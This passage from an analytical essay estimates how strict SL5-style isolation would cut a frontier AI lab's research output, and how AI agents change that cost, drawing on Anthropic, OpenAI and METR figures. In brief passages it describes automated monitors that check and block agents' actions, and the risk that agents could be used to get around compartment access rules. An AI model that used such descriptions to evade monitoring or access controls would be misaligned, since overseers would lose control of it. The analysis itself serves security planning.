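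Nevo argues that preparing for SL5 does not in itself slow AI progress. Cale makes a similar point in *Things I’d suggest to an AI lab CISO*, where one toy example is installing extra network cables in a building and leaving them unused. That seems right for cables and empty rooms, which cost money but hardly interrupt anyone. It is less true of replacing software, because researchers have to test the replacements and report what doesn't work.

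Some costs that look one-time would continue. The Apollo Research staff member points out that a company could avoid attacks hidden in outside software by writing its own versions, but new internal tools have few users to find their faults. Engineers who could otherwise be working on research would have to keep maintaining them.

Lasting slowdowns can also shrink as people learn. If better internal tools and shorter queues raised E from 0.70 to 0.85 over two years, output in the example would rise from 65% to 71%. If E returned to 1 but the developer still excluded 40% of its staff, output would reach only 77%.

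### What the model leaves out

The model has no term for ideas from outside. A researcher cut off from outsiders may keep working at the same speed on a worse idea, and the model would show no loss. The economists Hussinger and Palladini studied published 28% less after losing access to Google, so the effect of losing outside ideas could be as large as any in the table. But that figure already includes slower searching, so subtracting all of it from the 65% would count some losses twice.

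It also counts lost hours without accounting for the order in which work has to happen. If a project needs 20 experiments, each depending on the one before, and every experiment waits a working day for approval, the project takes four weeks longer even if nobody loses an hour. Teams that try many ideas in parallel would notice the delay much less.

A single average hides differences between teams. If a team that studies a protected model's internals lost 20 hours a week to waiting and the other assumptions stayed the same, its output would be about 51% of normal. This fits the Apollo Research staff member's expectation that interpretability research would be especially hard under strict security.

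Isolation may also make the same computing power less useful. Training one model across several sites may be infeasible if the data has to travel between them on encrypted drives. A developer with chips in several places might then have to train its largest model at a single site, though it might still use all its chips for experiments. Thiergart and colleagues mention a speculative workaround in which the sites train separately and combine their updates once a day.

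The example omits some effects that would reduce the slowdown. Researchers in a closed room might have fewer distractions, and people who sit together can learn more from each other. If these effects made each person 10% more productive, output would rise from 65% to 68%. To recover all the lost output, the remaining staff would have to be 2.4 times as productive, far more than any of the office studies suggest.

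## Does AI automation of research make isolation cheaper or dearer?

The estimate that an isolated developer would keep about two-thirds of its research output assumes that people do the research. AI agents now do much of it, and they need no commute or clearance. If a developer can run strong models of its own inside the isolated network, automation probably lowers the percentage of research it loses to isolation. But projects still spend much of their time waiting for people, and each week of delay holds up more work when research moves faster. As of late 2026, a frontier developer would probably lose a smaller share of its research to isolation than it would have before agents, but more research in total.

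### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold rise in the code its engineers merge "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Anthropic's best model as they would have without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

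Anthropic also rates how much of its AI research Claude handles, using an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or did large parts of the task under close direction in more than 90% of the work. It did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

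OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up very little of what agents produced.

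Both companies measured their own work, and both used AI models to judge how often agents succeeded. The newest outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

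The estimate is sensitive to METR's methods. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment. Still, METR and both companies agree that people direct most of the work and AI speeds it up.

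### Why agents could make isolation cheaper

An agent inside the network doesn't need a desk in a Red Zone or an escort, and it can work at night. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computers, and in about two hours Claude found the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken two to three days. An agent this capable could probably make many of the overnight repairs that isolated staff can't make from home.

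Agents can also work from offline copies, and some research needs little else. In one Anthropic project, agents worked on an open AI safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's result and the best possible one. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. But the agents' work was mostly running experiments, which an internet connection would have sped up very little.

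Agents could also provide some of the help that researchers get from colleagues. OpenAI says agents are very good at troubleshooting its internal research systems. Several of its teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had failed, but attendance has declined so much that one team stopped holding them. In a laboratory divided into compartments, a researcher could ask an agent for this help instead of finding a person with the right access. But the agent would have to be limited to the information her compartment allows, or researchers could use it to get around the access rules.

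An isolated laboratory would also need to move less across its boundary if it used its models mainly for its own research. *Threat Model*, part of the draft SL5 Standard, says that a primary use of SL5 is to protect a laboratory approaching fully automated AI research, and argues that at that stage a model is worth more for internal research than for serving customers.

The laboratory might also need fewer people inside. If 300 researchers could do the work that 1,000 do now, the private vetting described earlier would take 12,000 hours instead of 40,000 and need about seven investigators instead of 22. The laboratory could then fill every position even under a citizenship rule, though perhaps not with the best researchers.

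However, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has reported that it needs fewer researchers. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that junior posts make up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than before, and Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the share fell from 27% to 9%. Hiring managers put more weight on judgment and autonomy. A lab with fewer juniors depends more on experienced staff, who were the most likely to leave the American technology companies that ordered people back to the office.

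Agents need supervision instead of a clearance. At Anthropic, an automated monitor checks every action agents take on the company's main internal platform, usually within seconds. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A few seconds per action is a small delay compared with the months a person waits for a clearance, although the monitoring also uses computing power.

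### Adding agents to the output model

In the earlier example, isolation cut research labor to about 0.42 of normal, partly because some staff could not enter and partly because the rest worked more slowly. Now suppose that only a share h of a project's time depends on people, and that agents do the rest at full speed. If the steps have to follow one another, labor runs at

1 / ((1 − h) + h/0.42)

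of its normal rate. For example, if agents do 80% of a 100-hour project, their 80 hours stay the same and the people's 20 hours become 48. The project takes 128 hours, so labor runs at about 78% of normal. With the weight of labor at 0.5, as before, output is about 88% of normal.

| Share of project time that depends on people | Labor | Research output |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42% | 65% |
| 80% | 47% | 69% |
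| 50% | 59% | 77% |
| 20% | 78% | 88% |
| 10% | 88% | 94% |

Output would be higher if agents could do other useful work while people caught up. With agents doing 80% of the work, labor would be 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.42, or about 88% of normal, and output would be 94%. Output would be lower if agents had to wait for packages or approvals as well as for people. If isolation slowed the agents' work to 80% of its normal speed, output would be about 82%.

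The formula uses shares of time, which can differ greatly from shares of tasks or code. For example, agents might do 80 hours' worth of a 100-hour project in 8 hours, while people still need 20 hours for the rest. The project now takes 28 hours, and people account for 71% of them. Isolation stretches the 28 hours to about 56, so labor is 50% as productive as it would be without isolation, and output is 71% of what it would be. Automating four-fifths of the tasks has therefore raised output under isolation only from 65% to 71% of its normal level.

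This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human code review became a bottleneck once agents wrote more code.

The company's study of its own employment suggests that waiting for people takes up much of its agents' time. Business Today reports that by August, the agents that employees directed interactively were logging six times as many hours as the employees, but spent about 80% of that time waiting for human input. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, instead describes the figure as the share of delays that come from waiting for people. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, also took the study to mean that agents spend more time waiting for people than working.

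If people accounted for 80% of project time, output under isolation would be 69%, hardly better than with no agents. That is probably too pessimistic, because one person can direct several agents, and an agent with an unimportant task may wait for hours without delaying a project. Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

### Why isolation could become dearer

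Agents produce more material for people to approve. Even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time. If they made one request a day to move a file across a network boundary for every agent running at a time, and a person spent six minutes on each request, the reviews would take 3,000 hours a day, or the full working day of 375 people. Waiting times climb steeply when reviewers are nearly fully occupied, so a much smaller increase in requests could hold up research.

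Automated screening could remove most of this work. Anthropic's second monitoring system, which checks agents' activity afterwards, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 to people. At the same rate, one in 2,000, people would review 15 of the 30,000 daily requests. But that system is for detecting dangerous behavior, and deciding whether a training curve reveals a secret method may be harder to automate. A laboratory worried about foreign intelligence services would also be reluctant to let software decide alone.

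Automation would also make isolated staff depend more on the tools inside their network. A connected researcher whose usual model stops working can switch to another company's, but an isolated one has only what her employer has installed. If agents did 80% of the work and were unavailable for one day in a 20-day month, the laboratory could lose up to 4% of that month's labor.

OpenAI's July shutdown of the service that runs code for training had a similar effect. Reinforcement learning compute fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. The shutdown was deliberate, but it shows how much research can depend on one internal service. A laboratory could reduce the risk by keeping an older model on separate servers, though this would tie up some chips.

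Delays also mean more lost research as the pace of work rises. If AI has doubled the amount of research a laboratory does in a year, a one-month halt loses as much as a two-month halt did before.

Chips don't always sit idle during a delay, though. In the week after OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra, reinforcement learning on models of that class used 59% less computing. Use by other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the computing in the analysis and that the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers could switch to other work because the new rules covered only one class of models. A laboratory that isolated everything at once would have no unrestricted work to switch to, so it might do better to move its teams in stages.

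### Who can bring agents inside

Isolation reduces productivity most for developers without strong models of their own. In an online discussion about security at AI companies, someone argued to Cale that working without AI tools sacrifices more productivity as the tools become more useful. AI laboratories might be an exception, the person said, because they can run their own products inside the network. Cale agreed that an air gap would reduce productivity, but repeated the advice to start early.

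According to the same exchange, outside tools complicate the exception. An Anthropic employee who relies on the code editor Cursor could use it inside the isolated environment only if the two companies agreed to install it there. Repeating that for ten more products might be more trouble than Anthropic would accept. Agents may ease this problem over time by building simple replacements, but somebody has to maintain them.

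Staff estimates give some idea of how quickly a weaker model falls behind. Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model in October reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice the gain staff reported with an earlier model a few months before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and individual gains don't add up to the same gain for the company. The twelvefold figure is probably far too high. But if the gain doubled in a few months, an isolated organization that takes half a year to approve each new model would miss a growing part of that gain.

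The loss is large even under a more modest assumption. If agents double a researcher's output and an isolated organization has no agents, its labor in the earlier example falls from 42% to 21% of normal, and its research output falls from 65% to 46%.

A laboratory with its own models has to provide enough computing to run them. OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of agent computing a day in mid-August, at customer prices, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000. For 1,000 researchers working 250 days a year, that would come to at least $235 million a year, far above the $10 million implied by an ordinary software company's spending, though the laboratory's own expense would be below customer prices. Researchers would use the agents with or without isolation, but an isolated company has to reserve enough chips inside its network for the busiest hours, while a connected one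 can share chips between its staff and its customers.

### What decides between the two cases

Without agents, isolation reduced a year's research output by 35%. If AI has doubled yearly output, the total amount of research lost to isolation shrinks only if isolation reduces output by less than about 17.5%. In the model, that requires people to account for less than about a third of project time, or about a fifth if AI has tripled output. The nearest published guide to how much AI has raised output is METR's estimate that Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast as before, although that estimate is based on benchmark scores, not research output.

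People probably still account for more than a third of the time at both Anthropic and OpenAI, given how often they have to step in, but that may change quickly. Anthropic picked 129 moments in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude, and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the suggestion from Anthropic's best model to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But at 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Agents may soon need less correction on routine problems but still wait for people at the most important decisions.

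The threshold also depends on a laboratory's rules. If the laboratory in the example admitted everyone through private vetting, human work would run at 70% of normal speed instead of 42%, and output would be 91% of normal even if people still accounted for half of project time. Better access and shorter queues for the remaining human work could therefore raise output as much as automating more of it.

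Review is the other condition, and automation can make it easier or harder. Chan and colleagues separate the amount of oversight that research needs from the capacity to provide it. Agents leave detailed logs that make their work easier to audit than a person's, they free researchers to do more checking, and better models may make fewer mistakes. But they also generate more experiments and code per hour, and researchers who no longer write code may lose the detailed knowledge needed to find errors in it. Isolation adds the most delay when a laboratory requires human approval for each crossing and the approvers also direct the agents.

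### What to measure

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics of AI research automation to track human oversight and the pace of AI progress. Several would also help a laboratory predict how isolation would affect its output.

| Metric | What it would show about isolation |
|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | How much of a project depends on people, and how much of that is checking agents' work |
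| Lists of AI systems' permissions | Which steps agents can take alone, and so how many requests would reach a person |
| Number of researchers | Whether fewer people need to enter the secure rooms |
| Distribution of computing | How many chips agents use that experiments could have used |
| Share of research spending that goes to capital | How much labor matters compared with chips |
| Reviews of past oversight | Whether human approval finds errors that automated checks miss |

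Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, a company that divides its budget efficiently spends a fraction a of it on labor. If 70% of the research budget went to computing, a would be 0.3, and the 65% estimate without agents would rise to 77%. But spending on the chips that run agents should count as labor here, because agents do work that people used to do.

No published figure measures the human share of project time. The nearest is Anthropic's count of "meta-work" (setting up, directing and supervising AI systems), which rose from 10% of interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Neither number measures how long projects wait while people do these things. Anthropic's rating of who leads the work doesn't measure this either, because a task that Claude leads can still spend days in a review queue.

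Controlled trials would give better evidence but have become hard to run. Developers' reluctance to work without AI biases the results, and Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that time records are unreliable for people who run several agents at once. Many researchers at frontier laboratories work this way.

Outsiders have little evidence on automated AI research, and almost all of it comes from "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies, according to *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Anthropic plans to publish its measures of this automation regularly, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop confidential reporting for sensitive measures, perhaps with industry-wide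 totals. This might persuade companies to share figures on computing and spending that they won't publish.

A laboratory could test the effect of isolation on its own research by moving a few teams onto an isolated network, keeping similar teams connected, and recording how long each experiment in both groups waited for an agent, a reviewer or a researcher. If the isolated teams' extra waiting were mostly for reviewers, better screening would help. If it were mostly for researchers who had gone home, adding agents would help only if the laboratory also let the agents make more decisions on their own.
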